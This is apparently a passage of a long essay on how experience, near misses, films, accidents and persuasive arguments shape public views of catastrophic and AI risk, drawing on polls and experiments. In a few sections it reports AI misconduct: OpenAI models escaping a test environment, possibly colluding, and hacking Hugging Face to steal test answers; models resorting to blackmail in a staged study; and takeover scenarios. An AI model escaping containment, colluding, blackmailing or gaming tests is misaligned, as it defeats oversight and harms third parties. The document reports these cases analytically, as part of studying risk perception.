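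COVID-19 gave almost everyone alive some experience of a pandemic. In South Korea, an outbreak of MERS in 2015 and the government's poor handling of it had already caused panic. According to Hertwig and Wulff, many observers credit that episode for the country's fast response in 2020. Hertwig and Wulff also conjectured that COVID-19 might change the risk preferences of people who lived through it, especially those whose health or finances it damaged. The history of flood insurance suggests that any such change could fade.

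The effect of living through a disaster is hard to measure. In April 2023, three years into the COVID-19 pandemic, YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens how concerned they were about various possible causes of human extinction. More were concerned about nuclear weapons (66%) than about a pandemic (53%), even though all of them had just lived through a pandemic and almost none could have experienced a nuclear attack. Recent experience therefore does not determine which danger concerns people most. But without answers to the same question from before 2020, we can't tell whether COVID-19 raised or lowered concern about extinction from a pandemic. It could have raised concern by showing that pandemics happen, or lowered it by showing that humanity can survive one that kills millions.

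Successful prevention can weaken people's support for it, an effect Hertwig and Wulff call the "curse of success". Thanks to decades of vaccination, most people in recent generations have never seen measles. They may conclude that vaccination works, or that measles is nothing to worry about.

### Near misses

In a near miss, only luck prevents a disaster, as when a hurricane turns away from the coast or an officer doubts a computer that is reporting a missile attack. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that people learn the wrong lesson from such events because they count them as successes. In one of their experiments, people rated the manager of a space mission who had escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded. In another, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same information about failures but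 told only some of them about earlier near misses. Those who knew about the near misses felt safer and made riskier choices, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

Under Bayes' rule, the same event can raise or lower a person's belief in a danger, depending on how they classify it. Suppose that a dangerous warning system gives a serious false alarm in 10% of years and a safe one in 1% of years, and that with either system one alarm in ten leads to disaster. The chance of a near miss, meaning an alarm without a disaster, is then 9% a year with the dangerous system and 0.9% with the safe one. Someone who starts with a 20% belief that the system is dangerous should raise it to 71% after a near miss. If they record the year only as "no disaster", which has a 99% chance with the dangerous system and a 99.9% chance with the safe one, their belief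 falls to 19.9%.

However, feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Suppose instead that both systems give false alarms equally often, in 10% of years, and differ only in their safeguards, which fail one time in ten in the dangerous system and one time in a hundred in the safe one. Every alarm that ends harmlessly is mild evidence that the safeguards are good, and the same person should lower their probability that the system is dangerous from 20% to about 19%. So whether a near miss should raise or lower concern depends on whether people are more unsure about how often trouble starts or about how well it is contained.

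How people interpret a near miss can also change what they do next. Research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, highlighted by the security writer Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, found that people underestimate future danger and take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The effect can reverse when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

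Industries that have become very safe have few accidents left to learn from, so they depend on drawing the right lessons from near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, put the risk on US commercial flights at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. They also note that decades of research have found that success often makes organisations complacent.

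### A clean record

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and people often take that as a sign of safety. Eighty quiet years are better evidence of safety than ten, but they still leave a lot of uncertainty about the yearly risk. Someone who began by thinking yearly risks of 1% and 0.1% equally likely should, after those 80 years, still give the higher one about a one in three chance.

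Human extinction poses a further difficulty, because anyone alive to check the record will find that it has never happened. Imagine a thousand inhabited planets. Half face a 50% chance of extinction this century and the other half face none. A hundred years later, about 750 planets still have inhabitants, all with the same history of survival, and about 250 of those planets are dangerous. Survivors who reason by counting planets should lower the chance that theirs is dangerous from one in two to one in three. Some philosophers think they should lower it less, or not at all, because they could only ever have observed survival. On either view, the fact that people have never experienced extinction gives them little reason to rule it out.

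### Does using AI make people more worried?

For most dangers in this section, people with more safe experience are less concerned, but an early poll on AI found the opposite. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

Frequent users of AI were 26 points more likely than non-users to be concerned, but this doesn't show that using AI makes people worry. Age probably explains a good part of the gap, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with only 30% of those 65 and over, and young people were probably more likely to use the tools. Age probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because it would have produced a 30-point difference only if every frequent user had been under 30 and every non-user 65 or over, and the real groups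 overlap in age far more than that. Non-users were also less concerned about some other causes of extinction, which using AI tools could hardly explain, though the two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons. Concern may also have led some people to use AI, if they had read alarming things about it and wanted to try it for themselves.

Using AI might still raise concern. Someone who has a hundred harmless conversations with a chatbot learns that such conversations are safe, but may also find the chatbot more capable than they expected. That could worry them more if they think the danger lies in even more capable AI. Researchers could test this by giving free access to a random selection of people who don't use AI, then comparing their concern some months later with that of non-users who got no access.

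In a more recent poll, conducted between February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 US citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race. Overall, 41% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry, a difference well within the margin of error. Those who had worked in the industry were more likely to have a view, with only about 6% giving no answer either way, compared with about 14% of the public. The question was about technology in general, so the 41% can't be used to judge whether concern about AI has risen or fallen since 2023.

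The same survey asked separately about AI's effects on people's own lives and on society. People were fairly evenly divided about their own lives, with 30% calling the effects positive and 26% negative. They were much gloomier about society, with 29% positive and 43% negative. Social media showed the same pattern. People know their own lives firsthand but learn about society largely from what others tell them, so description may be causing more alarm than experience here. People may also think better of themselves than of others, as 90% trusted themselves to use technology responsibly but only 57% trusted individual people in general.

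## Vivid examples, stories and films

Most people have never lived through a nuclear war, a reactor meltdown or an AI system escaping from its developers. They know these events from news reports, films and their own imagination. A story can make a disaster seem more likely without giving evidence that it is. An event that is hard to imagine can also seem less likely than it is.

### Judging by what comes to mind

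Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something else makes the examples easy to recall. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter than by their third.

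People can sense how easy it would be to retrieve the examples without retrieving them. In another study, people had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make from nine letters in two minutes. Across 16 sets of letters, the average estimates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of words people produced.

With a one-off event there may be no examples to recall. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people then try to construct a story leading from the present to the event. They judge the event probable if they think of a compelling story, and very unlikely if they can't think of a reasonable one. Tversky and Kahneman supposed that many readers had felt that an accidental nuclear war was more likely after they saw a film about one. This was a remark at the end of the paper, not an experimental result.

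A film of this kind is weak evidence that the danger is high, because a director can make one whether or not it is. A viewer who had never realised that a faulty computer could start a war still has a good reason to raise their estimate of the risk, because they have learned a way it could happen, though a written paragraph could have explained that just as well.

### When imagining raises or lowers an estimate

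Experiments have tested whether merely imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game, but not to predict a better win-loss record. Asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no further difference, which suggests that the ease of picturing the event mattered more than any reasons they came up with.

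*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, first published in 1985) tested what happens when people imagine something harder to picture than an election or a football season. The researchers told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read that it caused familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle aches, while others read that it caused symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Some in each group only read the description, and others also tried to imagine having the disease.

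Students who imagined having a disease with familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it than students who only read about it. When the symptoms were unfamiliar, students who tried to imagine the disease thought they were less likely to catch it than those who only read about it. These two groups had read the same list of symptoms, so the strangeness of the symptoms can't explain the difference. The students who tried to imagine the disease seem to have taken their difficulty as a sign that they wouldn't catch it.

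If this result extends to catastrophes, asking people to imagine an unfamiliar one could backfire. Someone who tries to picture humans losing control over AI, and thinks only of a robot from a film, may come away less worried. A communicator would do better to describe an easy-to-follow sequence of events. This is a long extrapolation, because Sherman and colleagues studied a made-up illness and asked for ratings immediately. But it fits the suggestion that people judge an event very unlikely when they can't construct a story that leads to it.

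Difficulty imagining an event is also poor evidence that it won't happen. Tversky and Kahneman cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the largest loss worth preparing for. Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that players in a conflict underestimate their opponents' initiative because their own plans come to mind more easily. A mediocre chess player often discovers new moves by switching sides. People imagining a conflict with a highly capable AI may make the same mistake, and they can't check for it by switching sides.

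Rapid growth is hard to imagine too. When Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, the median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. Extrapolating the same way from the first few weeks of an epidemic would lead people to underestimate it.

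Imagination may be more useful alongside facts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers at Duke University asked people to imagine a scenario involving the virus and then estimate the risk of infection where they lived, before showing them the correct figure (MCAB Lab, *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*). People whose estimates were least accurate changed their sense of the risk the most, and those who had first imagined a relevant scenario learned more from the correction. The effects were still present one to three weeks later. This method needs a known local infection rate, and there is no equivalent figure for an unprecedented catastrophe.

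### More convincing and less probable

Details make a story easier to imagine, but each one is another thing that has to come true. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things happening together to be more likely than one of them alone. Kahneman and Tversky demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in the following year, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that did so. Every such earthquake flood is also a flood in North America, so it can't be more likely. But the average answer was 3.1% for the earthquake flood and 2.2% for a flood from any cause.

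Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations that year. The average estimate was more than three times as high for the longer story. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to believe.

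Critics, notably the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, have argued that people do much better when a question asks about frequencies, such as how many people out of 100 fit a description. That is a fair objection to treating the fallacy as a fixed defect of human reasoning. But asking about frequencies doesn't help much with catastrophes, because the next decade will happen only once.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is one such story. It describes, month by month, how a fictional American company automates its own AI research while racing a Chinese rival. In one of its two endings, the companies keep racing and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, developers slow down and some people keep control.

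Suppose a scenario has eight essential steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A ninth step with the same chance lowers it to about 13%, although it may make the story feel more complete. A real scenario has hundreds of details, so the chance of every one coming true is practically zero.

But the chance that AI causes a catastrophe includes every way it could happen, not only the chance that one story comes true in full. If there were thirty mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance, the total would be 30%. A reader of *AI 2027* can therefore err by believing the plot because it is detailed, or by dismissing the danger because the plot is unlikely.

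Splitting an outcome into separate paths can also make it seem less likely. In 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people gave lower estimates of an outcome's probability after learning the probability of each path to it. Each path is less likely than the outcome, and the smaller numbers seem to have lowered people's estimates even when they also saw the correct total. Earlier research had mostly found that describing causes makes an outcome seem more likely. The findings are compatible, since a vivid cause with no number attached may raise an estimate while a list of causes at 1% each may lower it. A report listing thirty routes to disaster with their probabilities might therefore alarm readers less than one good story would.

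Defenders of detailed scenarios reply that writing one forces people to state their assumptions about who acts, when and why, so that others can challenge particular steps. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) challenges *AI 2027* in this way, treating it as a chain from self-improving AI to superintelligence to a lethal conflict with human interests. El Louadi argues that none of the required steps had appeared by November 2025, and that talk of extinction distracts from job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies.

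El Louadi also writes that *AI 2027* presents disaster or human obsolescence as almost certain, which is a strong reading of a story with two endings. But the disagreement over individual steps is useful because later events can provide evidence about them. El Louadi listed autonomous strategic awareness among the things nobody had observed in AI. Eight months later, a group of OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. This is a reason to revise the 2025 assessment of AI autonomy, though it doesn't establish the other steps in the story. A bare statement that the chance of catastrophe is 10% would have given neither side anything so specific to check.

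Detailed scenarios have another drawback. Tversky and Kahneman warned that once people have a compelling scenario in mind, they find it harder to think of others, especially ones that end differently. Stating a scenario's assumptions can't remove this problem, but reading several conflicting scenarios should reduce it.

### What two disaster films changed

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. President Reagan had seen it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Many commentators expected it to turn the public against nuclear weapons.

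William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found very little change in opinion, a result they called unexpected (*Before and After "The Day After"*, 1986). The film may have changed so little because most viewers already thought a nuclear war would be horrific. Weeks of publicity had also described the film before anyone saw it, so some of its effect may have come before the first survey. And a viewer can be appalled by nuclear war and still support either disarmament or a stronger deterrent as the best way to prevent it.

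*The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, shows climate change causing a sudden ice age. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed American adults a few weeks later for *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). About half of those who had seen the film said it had made them more worried about global warming, and hardly any said it had made them less worried. About 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of people who hadn't seen the film. This gap may overstate the film's effect, because people who already care about the climate are more likely to see it.

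In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues gave cinema audiences questionnaires before and after the film, which largely avoids this problem. *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006) reports that viewers became more concerned about climate change and more motivated to act on it, but also came to think it was less likely to cause extreme events. Viewers had trouble separating science from fiction, and some may have discounted real dangers because they had just watched an absurd version of them.

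There is no good evidence on whether either film had effects lasting a year or more. A study of the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) provides better evidence because it tracked purchases instead of opinions. In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), the economist Grant Jacobsen compared areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with areas further away. Purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments to reduce emissions elsewhere, rose by about 50% in the nearby areas relative to the others. He found little sign that people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later.

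### Accidents in other countries

Unlike an event in a film, a distant accident actually happened, so it can be evidence, but that doesn't determine how much attention it gets. In *Ripples in a pond*, Slovic (1987) asked why some accidents have little wider effect while others turn into crises for a whole industry. He argued in *Perception of risk*, from the same year, that people treat some accidents as signals. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because people think they understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause enormous alarm if people take it as a sign that experts don't understand the technology.

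The next year Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues built this idea into a framework in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). Scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends each select some facts about an event, interpret them and pass them on, which can strengthen or weaken the alarm. The public's response then has its own consequences, such as new laws, lawsuits or falling property prices, and these can spread to other companies and technologies. The framework is useful for listing what to look for after an accident, but much less useful for predicting which accidents will cause alarm, since almost any outcome can count as either amplification or its opposite.

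*Availability Cascades*, a 1999 paper by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes one way alarm can reinforce itself. As more people talk about a danger, examples of it come to mind more easily, so it seems more plausible and still more people talk about it. Some join in because they take other people's worry as evidence, and others because they don't want to seem indifferent. People caught up in a cascade can mistake many repetitions of one report for independent evidence.

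The March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shows how widely responses to the same event can vary. WIN-Gallup International, a network of polling companies, surveyed 47 countries in the following weeks. Average support for nuclear power fell from 57% before the accident to 49% after it, while support in Japan fell from 62% to 39%. The pre-accident figures rely on people's memories of their earlier opinions, which their new opinions may have influenced.

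Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist had a better baseline for *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2013), because they had surveyed people in Switzerland about nuclear power five months before the accident. The 790 people they surveyed again just afterwards had become less accepting of nuclear power and less trusting of its operators. But those who had trusted the operators most beforehand still tended to trust them most. Most people had apparently interpreted the accident in line with the view they already held.

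Wouter Poortinga and colleagues compared British and Japanese surveys from before and after the Fukushima accident. British attitudes to nuclear power were largely stable, while support and trust fell steeply in Japan. Germany is about as far from Fukushima as Britain is, but its government shut the country's oldest reactors within days and by summer had decided to close all its reactors by 2022. Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and an earlier phase-out law to return to. The accident gave Germans and Britons much the same information about reactors, so the difference must have come largely from conditions that existed before it.

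The Fukushima disaster happened in Japan itself, and the change in opinion there lasted much longer than the effect of any of the films. In polling by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, supporters of restarting the country's reactors did not outnumber opponents until 2023, after a sharp rise in energy prices.

### Has an AI incident changed minds yet?

In July 2026 the public learned of an incident that could have served as a warning about AI. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a group of OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. It was the first publicly known case of a system of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by itself. Platformer wrote that few people seemed ready to accept what the incident implied.

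One obstacle was that much about the incident remained unclear. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not explained how the models worked together or how its own controls might have failed. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published 13 points for investigation, including whether two models had colluded. Without those answers, people could see the incident as either a dangerous loss of control or an ordinary security failure at a careless company. The attack also resembles a near miss because nobody died, and people can find that reassuring.

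Direct evidence on whether the incident raised concern is thin. Polls taken in the following months do show a worried public:

- Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared on 22 September.
- On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI at 73%.
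- In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% held that view, and that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

None of these figures measures the effect of the Hugging Face attack. Americans were already becoming more negative about AI before it happened. In March, an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll found more concern than excitement about AI and low trust in it. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, and among adults under 30 the figure fell from 30% to 20%. Surveys a year apart can't link that fall to any one event. Between July and October, Americans also heard company insiders warn about AI and followed election campaigns in which data centres were an issue.

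CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans, despite their worry, wanted to slow AI development but not halt it, and that they were optimistic about its scientific benefits. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the university's September poll that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The research on imagination would predict this, because criminals with a new tool are easier to picture than a machine with its own aims, but people may also simply think misuse is more likely.

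A repeated survey could come closer to an answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans some of the same questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July, mostly before the news broke. The change between those two rounds shows how fast opinion was already moving, and a third round could show whether it moved faster afterwards. It still wouldn't separate the effect of the attack from the effects of everything else that happened in the autumn. To do that, researchers could give a random half of a sample a factual account of the attack, give the rest an account of an ordinary hack by humans, and ask both groups about AI again a month later. They would need people who hadn't already heard about the attack, and such people become harder to find with every week of coverage.

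Researchers can stage a demonstration of a risk instead of waiting for an accident. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies had resorted to blackmail in a fictional office scenario its researchers had set up. But a sceptic can reply that the researchers designed the situation to produce bad behaviour, and the more contrived a test looks, the less it should change a viewer's beliefs about how the models behave in ordinary use.

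### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to change public opinion but not bad enough to be irreversible. Some historical evidence supports this hope. Roush (1994), in *Catastrophe and Control*, argues that the huge media attention to the disasters at Bhopal, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl taught ordinary citizens how complex technologies work and who controls them. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in December 1984, and within two years the US Congress had required companies to tell local communities about the hazardous chemicals they kept. A 1985 leak at a West Virginia plant owned by the same company also contributed to the change.

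The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania killed nobody, but it led to much stricter regulation of American reactors. It happened twelve days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown, so many Americans already had a story to help them interpret the news. Nobody can now separate the accident's effect from the film's.

These cases are a biased sample, because people mostly remember the accidents that changed something. The bombing of Hiroshima also shows that even an unmistakable demonstration of a danger can fail to produce agreement on how to control it. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union proposed a ban on atomic weapons. They couldn't agree on terms, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

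A further problem with AI is that humanity might not survive the first serious accident, and so could not learn from it. People who reject the warning-shot strategy also argue that it amounts to letting others die to make a point that could have been explained to them. They think most people could be persuaded but aren't paying attention, and that smaller incidents and plain explanation could be enough.

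A warning can also lead a country to increase the danger. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans took it as proof that Soviet rockets could reach them. Within a year, Congress approved large sums for science education and a new space agency, and the arms race sped up. An AI accident could have the same effect if people saw it mainly as proof of how powerful the technology had become. According to Ortutay and Sanders, President Trump was already resisting a slowdown in the autumn of 2026, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

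## What arguments about AI risk do to newcomers

Arguments are easier to study than accidents because researchers can choose who reads them. Since 2016, several research groups have shown people arguments that AI could end or permanently disempower humanity, and measured their views before and after. Average estimates of the risk usually rose, by about 1 to 11 percentage points. It is much harder to tell how much of the rise was due to persuasion.

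### Four essays and a placebo

*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports an experiment that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander ran in 2016 on more than 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. Each reader got one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. Four made the case for worrying about AI. The fifth, a placebo by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names and asked readers to rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10.

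Concern rose by an average of half a point. Readers of the AI essays were significantly more concerned afterward than readers of the placebo, but the differences among the four AI essays were not significant. Readers also rated separate steps in the argument. Their average rating of how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and their rating of how likely a hostile one was to defeat humanity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. The essays stressed different steps, but none was clearly better at raising ratings of the steps it stressed. Alexander suspected that people who became more worried in general had raised their ratings of everything, as the affect heuristic would predict.

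Few of these readers were newcomers. About 2% had never heard of the debate, and 60% knew it at least fairly well. Among the 38% who knew a little about it, concern rose by 0.8 points, which was not reliably more than the average rise.

A commenter objected that people could tell they had been given a persuasive essay, and might tend to agree with a blogger they admired. Alexander had foreseen part of this problem and asked only half the sample the opening questions, so the rest had no earlier answer to raise. The two halves changed in the same way, so people probably weren't deliberately adding to a number they remembered. But this comparison can't rule out a general willingness to agree, which would have affected both halves.

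### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such dangers, published a study in 2023 with 500 American and Dutch participants. Ten groups of 50 each saw a different news article or video about AI and extinction. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did. The Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven media items. Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

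Neither study had a control group or a later follow-up. Everyone answered, saw something alarming, and answered the same questions again.

The group's other main measure, its open question about three possible causes of extinction, is weaker still. The researchers counted a success whenever someone added AI to the list or ranked it higher the second time. In the first study, 40% of people did so on average. But someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will think of AI whether or not they believed it. The researchers also counted a fall in the ranking as no effect. If an irrelevant video led 20% of people to move AI up and another 20% to move it down, they would record the video as having raised awareness in 20% of viewers.

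### Arguments with and without objections

The most puzzling results come from AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. In 2024 this research group ran four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. People estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again. The headings introduced all eleven texts as arguments that AI might threaten humanity, but one text was a control that argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

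In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same probability twice, 20% moved up and 15% moved down. Among those who read a real argument, the average rose by about 1.3 points. A text about music was rated third most compelling, although only two texts did less to raise probabilities. If people rate a text about music as highly as an argument about extinction, their ratings are weak evidence of whether an argument has convinced them.

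An appeal to expert opinion did worst. It gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to human extinction, and a commenter on the results pointed out that many participants had started higher than that. The average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. Someone who starts at 24% and then learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate, so some of the people who moved "the wrong way" may have done so because they believed the text.

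In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If those who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average, and it now thinks the counterarguments caused the earlier fall. This is the most likely explanation, but the polls surveyed different people, and none assigned the counterarguments at random.

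Someone who lowers their estimate after reading an argument for the danger is not necessarily making a mistake. They may start at 24% because they have heard that clever people are worried and assume the case is strong. If they then read a short summary of the case, followed by objections that nobody answers, they may conclude that it is weaker than they assumed. Another commenter suggested adding a reply to each objection to see whether the estimates would rise again.

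### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. In the 35-minute conversation that followed, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, put common objections to Soares, and then the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after and wrote the study themselves.

Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed where they were. The less people said they had known about the subject, the more they tended to move:

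| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts, because people who know an argument have already taken it into account. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds may have decided in hindsight that they had known very little. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people. Alexander's larger experiment found no reliable difference by familiarity.

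The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a talk about extinction, and their median answer before the talk was already in the 40% to 60% range. AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median answer of 5% to nearly the same question, which left out the assumption about unimpeded companies. About 180 people attended the talk, and 40 of them answered only the survey given before it. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the survey afterward, the matched sample would make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

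The size of the change is also uncertain because people answered by choosing one of seven ranges, and the analysis counted each range as its midpoint. A change from 59% to 61% would have counted as 20 points, and a change from 41% to 59% as zero.

Kestin and Soares calculate that the pattern of ups and downs is 3,734 times as likely if attendees tended to move up as if up and down were equally likely. That is strong evidence against pure chance, but it is no evidence about why people moved. Persuasion would produce a rise, and so would social pressure, which Kestin and Soares list as a possible cause, so the pattern may be about equally likely under either explanation.

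### How an average can rise without persuasion

Random error doesn't favour higher answers, but it makes small effects hard to detect. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, each text had about 45 readers. If individual changes vary as much as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 15 points, each group's average would have a standard error of more than two points. That makes the music text too noisy a baseline for judging a rise of 1.3. In the whole poll, about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. A split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time if both directions were equally likely. Some of the movement was probably accidental, because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice, and people who answered with a slider changed their answers much more often in both directions.

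Demand effects favour higher answers. An extreme example is the pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach*, in which Wilson gave 100 people, including 20 friends and family, one of four short texts about AI risk. Wilson then asked whether the text had affected their concern, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. The options were "less concerned", "no change" and three degrees of "more concerned", so participants could easily see which answer Wilson hoped for. The study had no control text, and Wilson did not ask participants how concerned they were before they read.

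A little politeness could explain a small effect. If 13 readers in 100 each added ten points to please the researcher, the average would rise by 1.3 points. But such demand effects can't explain everything. In the first AI Impacts poll, people often called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimates. One participant in the polls rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. Politeness may have affected the ratings more than the probabilities.

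Hearing only one side can cause a real but temporary change in belief. Suppose someone at 20% hears three independent arguments that AI is dangerous, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Their estimate should rise to 67%. If they then hear three equally strong arguments against, it should return to 20%. A study that measured their estimate after only the first three arguments would report a rise of 47 points. A careful listener would move less, because they would expect an advocate to leave out the other side. The Harvard audience did hear objections, but Soares was there to answer them, whereas readers of the first AI Impacts poll saw objections with no reply. The opposite results may therefore have more to do with which side spoke last than with whether people heard both sides.

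### Which argument works best?

Campaigners can't learn from these studies which argument works best. In the second study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the average estimate by 11 points, and another *Time* article raised it by about 4. With 50 people per item and the same standard deviation of 15 points, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly 6 points between the best and worst of seven equally effective items. The most persuasive text in Wilson's pilot was a story about gradually losing control of AI, but the differences among the four texts were again not significant.

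In the main AI Impacts poll, the most effective arguments described familiar human processes going out of control, for instance through dangerous new tools. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile kind of agent ranked lower. This fits the idea that people worry more about what they can picture. But about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking could easily change in a larger poll.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared messages more directly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last of the six themes. The researchers, who want to mobilise the public, recommend campaigning on everyday harms instead.

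This result shows what people prefer to hear about. Nobody gave a probability before or after, so it doesn't show whether the messages changed beliefs, and the least popular message could have changed more beliefs than the most popular one. Each theme also had only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme, so the wording could explain some of the ranking.

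The Hugging Face attack has since given campaigners a concrete example. Based on focus groups in July and August, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the attack, and leaving catastrophe until the end. The polling firm reports that this order worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. Focus groups can show how people react to a message as they hear it, but these did not test whether anyone's beliefs changed.

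### Conversations with chatbots

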